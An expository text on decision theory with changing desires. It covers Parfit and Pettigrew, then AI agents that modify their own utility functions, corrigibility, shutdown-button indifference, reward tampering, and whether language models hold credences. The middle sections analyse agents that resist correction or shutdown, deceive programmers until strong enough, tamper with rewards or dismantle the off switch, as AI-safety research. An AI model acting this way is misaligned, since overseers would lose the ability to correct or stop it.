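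Most of us think the crew should obey the first order, and the deliberative version of the present-aim theory can explain why. The song distorts Ulysses's judgment, and even while it lasts, he would not want to go to the Sirens if he were thinking clearly.

Parfit's Russian nobleman is a harder case. He is a young socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later changes his mind and asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing.

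Suppose that in middle age he does ask her. He may be well informed and clear-headed, but care more about keeping the estate than he used to. The instrumental and deliberative versions support both the young man in signing the document and the older man in trying to revoke it, so they don't settle which of the two his wife should obey. Parfit thinks it natural to speak of successive selves when psychological connectedness has weakened markedly. If she thinks of her husband in this way, she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it. But someone who sees a single man with new opinions will ask why a decision he made when he was young should bind him forever.

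Pettigrew gives a more ordinary version. Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement that commits his pension scheme to giving 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He wants to sign now, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. On the subjective reading, this forecast is no evidence that he is wrong about charity. But he would be giving away his retired self's income, and signing gives no weight to that self's desires, which will be as much his own as his present ones are.

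### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group with different desires. She should use her present credences, but replace her present utilities with a weighted average. If U₁ to Uₙ are her utility functions at different times in a possible state of the world s, the combined utility of s is

w₁U₁(s) + … + wₙUₙ(s),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ are not negative and add up to 1. She then chooses the option with the highest expected combined utility. Giving all the weight to the present turns this into the ordinary rule of acting on present desires. Pettigrew defends averaging on the principle that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the attitudes of the people whose views it combines.

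He applies the rule to Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now values conservation work at 5 and police work at 3, because the police would give her little room to make her own decisions. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and she would then value police work at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight w and her future self weight 1 − w, the police job scores 3w + 10(1 − w) and the conservation job scores 5, so she should join the police if w is less than 5/7. With equal weights, the police job scores 6.5 and the conservation job still scores 5.

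The result can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to adopt a child who is equally likely to be quiet or lively. She now assigns a utility of 2 to adopting, whatever the child's temperament, and 1 to not adopting. Her utility for not adopting will stay the same. If she adopts, living with the child will change her utility to 6 for adopting a child with its temperament and −10 for adopting one with the other, even before she has worked out which temperament it has.

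Her later self values adopting in general at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2. With equal weights, adopting scores (2 − 2)/2 = 0, which is less than 1. If we consider each temperament separately, her later self assigns 6 to the one the child actually has, and adopting scores (2 + 6)/2 = 4. Pettigrew resolves this by describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of her selves ever cares about. That includes the child's temperament, so she should adopt.

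### A common scale for different times

Averaging also has the problem that arose in comparing rich and poor people, because each utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit. Suppose someone now values option A at 1 and option B at 0, but will later value A at 0 and B at 0.6. The table shows the equally weighted averages, first with these figures and then with her later utilities multiplied by 10.

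| | Utility now | Utility later | Average | Later utility × 10 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 6 | 3 |

The first average favours A and the second favours B. But multiplying by 10 changes none of her later preferences, even between gambles, so we can't use those preferences to choose between the averages.

In Aneri's case the choice of zero matters too. If we subtract 4 from all the utilities of her future police self, we still describe that self's preferences correctly, but police work is worth 6 to that self instead of 10. With equal weights, joining the police scores 4.5, less than the 5 for conservation. The subtraction affects only one side of the comparison because that future self exists only if she joins the police.

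One proposal is to give everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying possibilities. Each new horror becomes his worst outcome, which raises the utility of everything else, including a lemon ice cream, though he wants it no more than before.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested using empathy to compare different people's utilities. To apply this to her own changing desires, Aneri would ask herself whether it is better to be her present self in one situation or her future self in another. But some of the changes that make these decisions difficult are hard to imagine in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't imagine experiences such as becoming a parent before they have them.

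The philosopher Jacob Ross compares moral theories by finding outcomes on which they agree. Aneri can only partly do the same with things she will always like as much as she does now, such as chocolate and vanilla ice cream. A complete outcome also includes her career, and becoming a police officer changes how much she values every such outcome. At most, she can say that replacing vanilla with chocolate will always add the same amount of value. This fixes the unit of her utility scale, which is enough for choosing between A and B if the same later self will exist either way. But Aneri also needs a fixed zero, which this comparison doesn't provide.

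Pettigrew's own answer is to compare changes in desire over time with differences between desires at one time. Suppose the person choosing between A and B now values a third option, C, at 0.6. She judges that her desire for B will grow by as much as C now exceeds B, which is 0.6, and that her desire for A will shrink by as much as A now exceeds B, which is 1. On her present scale, her later utilities are then 0 for A and 0.6 for B. These two judgements fix both the zero and the unit of her later utilities, so multiplying them by 10 would misrepresent how strongly she will want B. If she gives her present and later utilities equal weight, she should choose A.

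A formalist can't accept this answer, because the judgements compare strengths of desire at different times and no preferences at a single time could settle them. Pettigrew, a realist, thinks that stronger desires cause stronger hopes and deeper disappointments and lead people to take greater risks, so the judgements can be right or wrong. He thinks it is reasonable to ask people for them, since they involve only differences between desires, not absolute strengths. But someone deciding whether to become a parent has to make these judgements before the change, and if Paul is right that she can't imagine how a parent feels, she may not be able to tell how much her desires will grow.

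## Artificial agents that can rewrite their own utility function

People usually can't choose their future desires, but a computer program that can edit its own code might be able to, and its designer must decide how it should evaluate such an edit. Suppose the program maximises expected utility and can replace its present utility function, U_1, with another, U_2. Keeping U_1 may have the higher expected utility according to U_1, while switching has the higher expected utility according to U_2. The instruction to maximise expected utility doesn't settle the choice until the designer specifies whether the program should evaluate future outcomes with its present utility function or its later one.

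### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all systems that can improve themselves will protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, he imagines a malicious arsonist persuading an agent that loves books to adopt the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal for the rest of its existence. An agent that foresees this and judges it by its present desires will refuse the change.

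Omohundro allows three exceptions. In one, an agent has the odd goal of storing, for as long as possible, a utility function that is zero everywhere, which it can achieve only by changing its own function. In another, an agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use.

The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves other agents. Suppose a rival can take 3 units from an agent, and the agent can strike back only by losing another 5. Revenge after the theft would only add to the agent's loss, so the rival expects none. But if the agent gives itself a strong desire for revenge and shows the rival its new utility function, the rival may leave it alone. If it does, the agent is 3 units better off by its original utility function, and so has a reason under that function to replace it.

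### Hibbard's theorem

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into mathematics. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of what the agent has done and observed. In Hibbard's model, a policy π picks two things after a history h: an action a′ and a policy π′ to follow from then on. The value of π is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γv(π′, ha′).

Here u(h) is the utility of the history so far, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The last term is an average over what the agent might observe after doing a′. The same u appears at every step, so the agent evaluates what its later policies do by its present utility function.

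Let π* be the policy that always picks the pair with the highest value. Hibbard proves that π* never replaces itself. Suppose that, after some history, switching to another policy had a higher value. Since the value is an average over possible observations, the other policy must have a higher value than π* after at least one of them. But π* picks the pair with the highest value after every observation, so this is impossible.

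The proof assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent keeps its current policy unless another is strictly better.

Hibbard adds that his theorem still lets the agent improve its beliefs. The agent can't use its old predictions to judge whether a new way of predicting the world is better, but it can check which one better fits its past observations. On the subjective reading, there are no observations that a utility function has to fit.

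### A model with three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when goal preservation fails. In their model, each action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a utility function for the next step:

a_t = (world action, u_{t+1}).

If the agent chooses u_{t+1} = u_t, it keeps its current utility function. After each action, the agent receives an observation, called a percept, from the environment. Each utility function assigns every step a utility from 0 to 1, and the agent adds these up with a discount factor. If the factor is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

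In a second version of the model, the agent's action directly determines its next policy. This makes little difference, because every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the agent follows the policy and 0 otherwise.

To score a possible future, the agent needs a utility function and a prediction of its own future actions. The designer can base each on the agent as it is now or as it would be in that future, and Everitt and colleagues define three agents by these choices.

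| Agent | Utility function that scores a future step | Policy that the agent expects to act at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now |
| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will have then |

The realistic agent resembles a person who follows the present-aim theory and knows that her later self will do the same with different aims.

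One example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Its first utility function, u_1, is the reward it receives. But the interface has a bug that lets the agent type a certain command to replace u_1 with a function that gives every history a utility of 1.

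Suppose normal play is worth 0.6 a step by u_1. After the command, good and bad moves are equally good by the new function, so the agent plays carelessly, which is worth only 0.1 a step by u_1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady 0.6 adds up to 6 and a steady 0.1 to 1. Counting from the first step after the choice, the totals are:

| Agent | Keep u_1 | Type the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
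| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps u_1 |

The hedonistic agent gets 10 because the new function will score each later step at 1. The ignorant agent uses u_1 throughout, but predicts that it will play as well as ever. Only the realistic agent correctly calculates how much chess success, as measured by u_1, will follow from each choice.

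### Why the theorems hold

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result about each agent, and the proof for the hedonistic agent is short. A policy that always installs the constant function gets 1 at every step, and no utility function exceeds 1, so no other policy can have a higher value. This holds whichever policy the agent expects to be followed, because the constant function assigns 1 to every action.

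In the worst case they describe, a hedonistic agent ends up caring only about surviving to enjoy its easy utility, and becomes hard to stop. They also allow that it might not mind being shut down, and don't say which outcome to expect. A function that assigned 1 to every history, including those in which the agent no longer exists, would give the agent no reason to survive. The danger comes from functions that provide utility only while the agent is running or while nobody changes the function back.

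The ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in one self-modification. It predicts its later actions from its present policy, so it expects the same actions either way, and neither its beliefs about the environment nor its utility function takes modifications into account. The agent may therefore pick either policy. It could rewrite its code or wreck its own circuits by accident, with no expected loss.

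An ignorant agent could have a detailed and accurate model of its own code. It is called ignorant because its designer defined value in a way that leaves that knowledge out when the agent compares options.

The proof for the realistic agent takes more work, because this agent may change its policy as long as the change does no harm by u_1. Suppose its present policy is optimal by u_1, and it is considering a replacement that would lose 0.5 units by acting badly after a percept with a probability of 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, adopting the replacement would lose an expected 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0045 units compared with keeping a policy that acts well after every percept. An optimal policy has no avoidable loss, however small, so the next policy must also be optimal after every percept. The same reasoning applies to each later policy. The proof requires the agent to give every percept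 a probability above 0, because otherwise the loss could be 0.

This result is stronger than Hibbard's, which required ties to go to the existing policy. A realistic agent can break ties in any way. For example, it might adopt a faster program that plays the same moves, but it won't adopt one that plays worse.

Omohundro's exceptions are consistent with the theorem because the theorem's assumptions exclude them. In the model, utility can't depend directly on which utility function the agent has stored, and storing one uses no resources. The environment also can't respond to self-modifications, so an agent can't deter rivals by letting them see that it has given itself a desire for revenge.

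### What the realistic agent can still get wrong

The theorem applies only to the path the agent takes. The agent's later policies can include terrible plans for positions its own moves will never lead to, since such plans don't affect the expected total. Those plans would matter if something outside the model, such as a hardware fault, put the agent in one of those positions.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification does. A realistic agent that thought the command only changed the colour of the board would have no reason to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in later work.

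The theorem also doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with its inputs. The chess agent's u_1 is the reward it receives, so it could alter the chessboard program to report a reward of 1 at every step, without changing u_1. Under u_1, this is worth 10, compared with 6 for playing properly. Omohundro makes the same point about a robot with a register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase the number without playing chess, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win games.

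Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw observations. He compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he judges that they are happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Someone who cares about the dogs themselves has a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two small examples and doesn't claim a general proof. The approach also requires the designer to specify "dogs" in a way that will match something in a model the agent hasn't learned yet.

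### A mistaken goal

A realistic agent protects u_1 whether or not u_1 is what its designers meant. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that maximises U and then learns that its programmers intended it to maximise a different function, U*. This changes its beliefs about the programmers but doesn't make U* any more attractive when judged by U. If the programmers switch it to U*, it will stop pursuing U, so it has an incentive to prevent the switch. It might behave as if it already had U* until it was powerful enough to resist them.

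"Corrigibility" calls an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with correction. Such an agent wouldn't resist or deceive its programmers, would repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and would build other agents only if those were corrigible too.

One might try to get this behaviour by adding penalties for deception to U. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so the penalties would only encourage it to look for ways to mislead them that U doesn't define as deception. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

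Pettigrew's averaging rule for people is a compromise, since it gives some weight to the utilities an agent would have after a correction. But it would also give weight to the constant function. In the chess example, suppose the present function has weight w and the later one 1 − w. Typing the command scores w × 1 + (1 − w) × 10, and keeping u_1 scores 6. With equal weights, the command scores 5.5 and the agent keeps playing chess, but if w is below 4/9, it types the command. The weights alone don't distinguish a correction that the designers want from an easy way to score highly.

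### Compensating the agent for being shut down

In *Utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong (2010) suggested making the agent indifferent to correction. He imagines a person who guards an AI and keeps a finger on a detonator. The threat may achieve little, because the AI can try to gain control of the detonator or of the person. If the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to try.

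Soares and colleagues study a simpler case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent gets its normal utility unless someone presses the button, in which case it gets a fixed utility c for shutting down. The designers must choose c so that the agent neither prevents nor causes a press, and two theorems in the paper show that a bad choice can lead the agent to do either.

Suppose an agent will get 10 units if it works normally and nobody presses the button, and the probability of a press is 0.5. The agent can give up 1 unit to either mislead the programmers, which lowers this probability to 0.1, or alarm them, which raises it to 0.9. The table gives the agent's expected utility for three values of c.

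| Action | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Pay 1 to make a press less likely | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Pay 1 to make a press more likely | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

If c is below 7.75, the agent accepts a loss to prevent the button from being pressed, and if c is above 10.25, it accepts a loss to get the button pressed. The second failure may be worse than it sounds because an agent that wants someone to press the button might deliberately cause harm to alarm them. If c = 10, the agent values being shut down exactly as much as carrying on, and it won't accept a loss to prevent or cause a press.

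That result holds only if the agent loses some utility by interfering with the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) points out that the agent might find a use for the button's parts. If it gets 10 units of utility whether or not anyone presses the button, but 10.1 if it dismantles the button first, it will dismantle it. We could raise the compensation to make the agent indifferent between these options too, but then its utility function would no longer determine which it chooses. If it settled all such ties by asking a human, it would have to ask whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and there would be little point in making it autonomous.

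The compensation can also be a term that the agent recalculates as circumstances change. *Utility indifference*, a page on Arbital, describes the aim as joining two utility functions with a switch. The agent should want to preserve the switch, but should not want to press it or to stop others from pressing it. A version of *Utility indifference* on LessWrong adds a term to the second function, equal to the best expected utility available under the first function minus the best available under the second. It reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found a flaw in this formula, and says that a minus sign in front of a utility function is a reason for suspicion.

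### Agents that plan as if nothing will change

Instead of adjusting the agent's utilities, as indifference does, one can adjust its predictions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes agents that act as if a shutdown or a software change were certain not to happen, and cites Armstrong's result that this is, in a certain sense, equivalent to indifference.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) develop the idea for agents that maximise a numerical reward. They use a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's first reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. The agent can also flip the signs itself by standing on two other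 squares.

A standard agent maximises whatever reward it will receive, so, like the hedonistic agent, it has a reason to change its utility function. It sets the values of rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both.

In the first step of the remedy, the agent evaluates the future with its present reward function. But if this function changes, the agent's later choices may conflict with its earlier ones. It could push rocks into the goal area on Monday, then push them out on Tuesday to make room for diamonds. The paper calls such behaviour time-inconsistent and distinguishes two ways of planning for it.

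A "TI-considering" agent, which is another name for the realistic agent, takes into account that its later actions will follow its later reward function. It avoids the user so that it will keep wanting rocks, much as Ulysses had himself tied up so that he would stay on course.

A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function would control all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or to visit the squares that flip the signs. It passes the user on its way to the rocks, and the user corrects its reward function. From then on, it collects diamonds.

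| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Neither seeks nor avoids changes | Diamonds |

The TI-ignoring agent makes the same two choices as the ignorant agent of 2016, which seemed careless in the chess example. Its indifference to changes in its reward function is a weakness if the likely changes are accidents, but it is useful if they are corrections. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that a designer should decide whether to use such an agent by asking whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

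Their conclusions also depend on assumptions. For the TI-ignoring agent, the reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate, which is close to Shulman's case of revenge. The rewards must also depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function the agent has.

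### Learning about a goal that stays fixed

A designer who expects to correct an agent might let it learn what to value. If learning means replacing the agent's utility function, u_1, with better ones as evidence comes in, a realistic agent has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because each replacement would make it less effective at maximizing u_1.

The problem changes if the agent has one permanent goal, such as giving the user whatever the user wants, but is unsure what the user wants. Passing the user on the grid then gives the agent evidence. Its credence that the user wants diamonds rises, so it wants diamonds more, but this desire is derived from a basic desire that hasn't changed. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning, and their direct-learning agent visits the user as soon as it can.

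Such an agent can also have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering a plan with a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to the user and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected utility of 2, and shutting down has a utility of 0. If the user knows whether the plan is good and will stop a bad one, leaving the decision to her has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent does best to keep the switch working because her decision is based on information that it lacks.

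The advantage disappears if the user decides badly. If she stopped half the good plans and allowed half the bad ones, leaving the decision to her would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the agent would do better to ignore her. *AGI Safety Literature Review* likewise notes that such an agent may disregard a shutdown command from a human who is likely to choose poorly.

A more serious difficulty is that the programmers might get the permanent goal wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell the agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and plan to complain if it does anything alarming. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and then resist being switched off while it drugs them. It could learn from the programmers' complaints how satisfied they were, but the complaints couldn't persuade it that satisfaction was the wrong goal.

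In Carey's numerical example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the agent count the −50 as +54. A faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human says. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, which lowers the expected total by 2.5. Even if the agent got 2 in every other case, the expected total would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so no instructions from the human can make the arrangement worthwhile.

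An off switch doesn't help if the agent can decide whether to obey it, since a faulty agent sees no reason to stop. If the programmers make shutdown automatic, the human can recommend the safe action and switch off any agent that ignores the advice. This yields 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the agent works properly and 0 in the rest, for an expected total of 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the place where the switch works if it can, which makes the expected total negative again.

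These figures show that a mistake can remove an agent's incentive to accept correction, but they don't show how often this would happen. An agent that starts with the right goal and sensible credences about what the human wants can still expect to do at least as well by deviating from instructions only when its evidence supports doing so. Carey objects that we want an off switch precisely for cases in which the goal or the credences are wrong.

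Everitt and colleagues discuss an alternative that doesn't require the designer to specify how the user's behaviour reveals her wishes. The agent pursues the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. On the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent can work out that the user would then have corrected it to value diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by manipulating the user, because manipulation wouldn't change what would have happened under the safe policy. For the same reason, it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

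Both kinds of learner can have an incentive to get more information than the user wants to give, for example by interrogating her. The paper suggests a safeguard in which the agent plans as if its way of learning would never change. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing that way of learning if it causes trouble.

### Applying the model to trained systems

A program that learns from rewards may play differently each week, but it can still be following one policy that prescribes different moves after different histories. Much of what looks like a change of goals during training therefore isn't self-modification in the 2016 model.

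How a program learns may also affect which kind of agent it resembles. SARSA and Q-learning, two standard learning methods, estimate how much reward will follow an action. SARSA bases its estimate on the action the program actually takes next, and Q-learning on the best action it could take next. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some forms of SARSA may be naturally TI-considering and that methods like Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. If so, a designer could affect how an agent responds to correction by choosing a learning method, without deciding whether the agent should plan for its own changes.

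Their theorems concern the objective that a system is trained to maximise. They set aside the possibility that training produces a model with a different objective. If it does, a proof that the training objective gives no reason to resist correction would not show that the model has no such reason. Whether a language model has a utility function at all is a further question.

If a system does have one, how much it would give up to keep or replace its utility function would be better evidence of its type than a simple refusal to change. In the chess example, the realistic agent would give up as much as 5 units to keep its utility function, the hedonistic agent would give up as much as 4 to replace it, and the ignorant agent would give up nothing either way. A system that declines a change requiring no sacrifice could therefore be either realistic or ignorant. Even a system that gives something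 up to avoid a change might have another reason, such as a trained aversion to editing files, so an experimenter would also need to check whether it accepts edits of the same kind that leave its goals unchanged.

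## Whether a language model has one set of beliefs and desires at a time

The chess agent's designers gave it a utility function, but nobody writes one for a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program is good at predicting the next word in a text, and further training turns it into an assistant. The assistant will answer questions about how likely something is and which of two outcomes it prefers. Before treating those answers as a record of credences and utilities, we have to decide which agent they describe and at what time.

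### Weights, conversations and characters

The weights normally stay the same while people use the model. Everything particular to one conversation is in its text, which the program uses to compute each new word. Thousands of conversations can run on the same weights at once without affecting each other.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list three candidates for what has the beliefs. The first is the model, meaning the weights. The second is an instance, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation so far. The third is something in between, such as the model while it plays a particular character. They take these from earlier work by David Chalmers, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, and by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman.

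| Agent | After a new message | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same agent with the same beliefs, given a different input | Changed beliefs, or a new agent |
| Instance | Same agent at a later time, perhaps with new beliefs | Unclear, if someone continues the old text on the new weights |
| Character | Same agent, unless the message replaces the character | Same agent, if the new weights play the same character |

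Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a train being late, then 0.8 after a user mentions that the track work has overrun. If the agent is the instance, its beliefs have changed, and we can ask whether it conditionalized. If the agent is the weights, its beliefs have not changed. The two numbers are P(late) and P(late given an overrun) from a single function that stays fixed until the next retraining, so comparing them tests coherence at one time. If the agent is a character, it remains the same agent after the news about the track work, but the instruction "answer as a gloomy conspiracy theorist from now on" replaces it with a different one.

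For an instance, a moment lasts only until the next word, even if the model writes that word itself. Many recent models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and their beliefs may have changed by the end. But an instance is easier to question at a single moment than a person is, because an experimenter can copy a conversation exactly and ask each copy a different question, whereas a person has to answer one question after another.

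### The probability of the next word

At each step, a language model computes an exact probability for every token (a word or part of a word) it might write next, and the program usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. They are not necessarily the model's credences.

The probability a language model gives a word measures how likely that word is to come next in the kind of text the model has been given. Suppose a model is given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is" and assigns 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.1 to "a", 0.05 to "not" and 0.01 to "Sydney", with the rest spread over other words. The 0.7 does not mean that the model is 70 per cent confident that Canberra is the capital, because "a planned city" and "not Sydney" would also continue the sentence truthfully. If the sentence is instead spoken by a quiz contestant in a story, and we have already read that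 he got the answer wrong, "Sydney" might rise to 0.8, though the story contains no evidence about Australia.

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible continuations of a text obey the axioms automatically, but they are probabilities of pieces of text rather than propositions. "It will rain" and "Rain will fall" express the same proposition, so a coherent agent has the same credence in both. But they are alternative continuations of a text, and a model may give one a hundred times the probability of the other. Similarly, when a model writes "there's a 30 per cent chance of rain", the stated probability of rain is 0.3, while the probability that the model would write "30" at that point might be 0.45.

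Multiple-choice questions make a model's output probabilities more like degrees of belief, because the model has only a few possible answers. But a model that gives the letter B a probability of 0.6 will choose it six times in ten, whereas a person who is 60 per cent confident of B and wants to be right will choose it every time. Users can also change the model's probabilities with a setting called temperature. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so 0.6 against 0.4 becomes about 0.69 against 0.31, but this presumably doesn't make the model more confident about the world.

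### Arguments for and against

The best case for attributing beliefs and desires to language models relies on prediction. Smolin and Wilder quote Goldstein and Lederman as holding that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. This is close to how Lewis interprets Karl. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella, decline a bet on sunshine and advise a cyclist to take the train. If we can predict all three by supposing that the model is rational and has a high credence in rain, then on this view it has that credence, even if nobody can find it in the weights.

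On the opposing view, there is no single agent to interpret. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite Murray Shanahan and colleagues for the idea that a language model is a superposition of countless possible characters and has no stable identity. A guessing game shows what this could mean. A person who has secretly chosen an object has it in mind before the first guess. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a similar game in which a model secretly picks a target and answers yes or no to a user's guesses, and reports that the target shifted between turns. If the text doesn't record the choice, there may be no fact about which object the model had chosen, only a range of objects that fit its answers. Even so, the model could still have a stable credence about something else, such as whether it will rain.

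Goldstein has also argued that models which sample the probabilities they state can't be ideally rational. Suppose a model says 0.6 for rain half the time and 0.7 the other half, and is equally likely to say 0.4 or 0.3 for no rain. If we ask the two questions separately, half the time the answers won't add up to 1. People's answers vary too, so this counts against perfect rationality more than against having beliefs at all.

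A model might also have beliefs and misreport them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a system that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about rainfall but have no measurement of sunshine. One system might give its own best guess about the sunshine, while another might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' judgements are correct throughout training, both systems get the highest possible score. The paper proves that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. The theorem doesn't establish how often such training fails.

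Some researchers avoid the issue through their definition of "belief". *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that defer too readily to users, uses the word for the probability a model states and makes no assumption about the model's internal state. This definition is enough for checking whether the stated probabilities obey Bayes' theorem, but not for using them to explain what the model does.

### One number behind sixteen answers

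Smolin and Wilder applied the predictive test to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, working out which player is secretly the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They wrote 16 prompts for each case, using three to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision.

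Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. If a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, an agent that maximises expected utility should act whenever its credence is above 1/3. It should use the same threshold if acting is a bet that wins 2 points when the event occurs and loses 1 when it doesn't.

Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

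log[P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β × log[z / (1 − z)],

where α and β are fixed for each prompt and β is positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable improvement. For the best models, one plain request for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

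Ranking cases correctly doesn't show that z is a credence, because Zynda's 9P + 1 would rank them the same way. The decision thresholds are better evidence. In all three wordings, GPT-5.6 Terra began to act at a z close to the one its instructions implied. Weaker models often began to act only at a higher z when the prompt described the act as a bet.

The study measures stability across wordings and pools answers from separate contexts, so z belongs most naturally to the weights, given a description of the case. Each case has only one uncertain proposition, so the results don't show whether a model's credences in several propositions are consistent with each other.

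In a further experiment on single instances, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times without settling on a number, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Some of a model's apparent inconsistency is therefore due to differences between instances that are each more consistent. Evidence from one instance still helped to predict another, though usually less well than evidence from the same instance.

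### Related probabilities in one chat or several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether credences in several propositions fit together. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether a bookmaker could make a Dutch book from the answers. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a critics' rating of at least 95 per cent than one of at least 90 per cent. When they asked each question in a new chat, a bookmaker could exploit more than half the sets of answers for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked related questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B failed in only one.

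If the weights are the agent, inconsistent answers in separate chats are evidence that its credences are incoherent, because the answers belong to one agent at one time. If each instance is an agent, the answers belong to different agents, like the bets of Christensen's husband and wife. Asking every question in one chat keeps the answers within one instance, but the model can then use its earlier answers to make later ones consistent. After writing 0.6 for an event, for example, it can use that number to write 0.4 for the event not happening, so we can't tell whether its credences were consistent before the first question.

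### Beliefs in one chat and decisions in another

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that models state with the decisions they make. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They asked for the probability that a patient had the condition in one context, and in another they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They used separate contexts so that stating a probability would not influence the decision.

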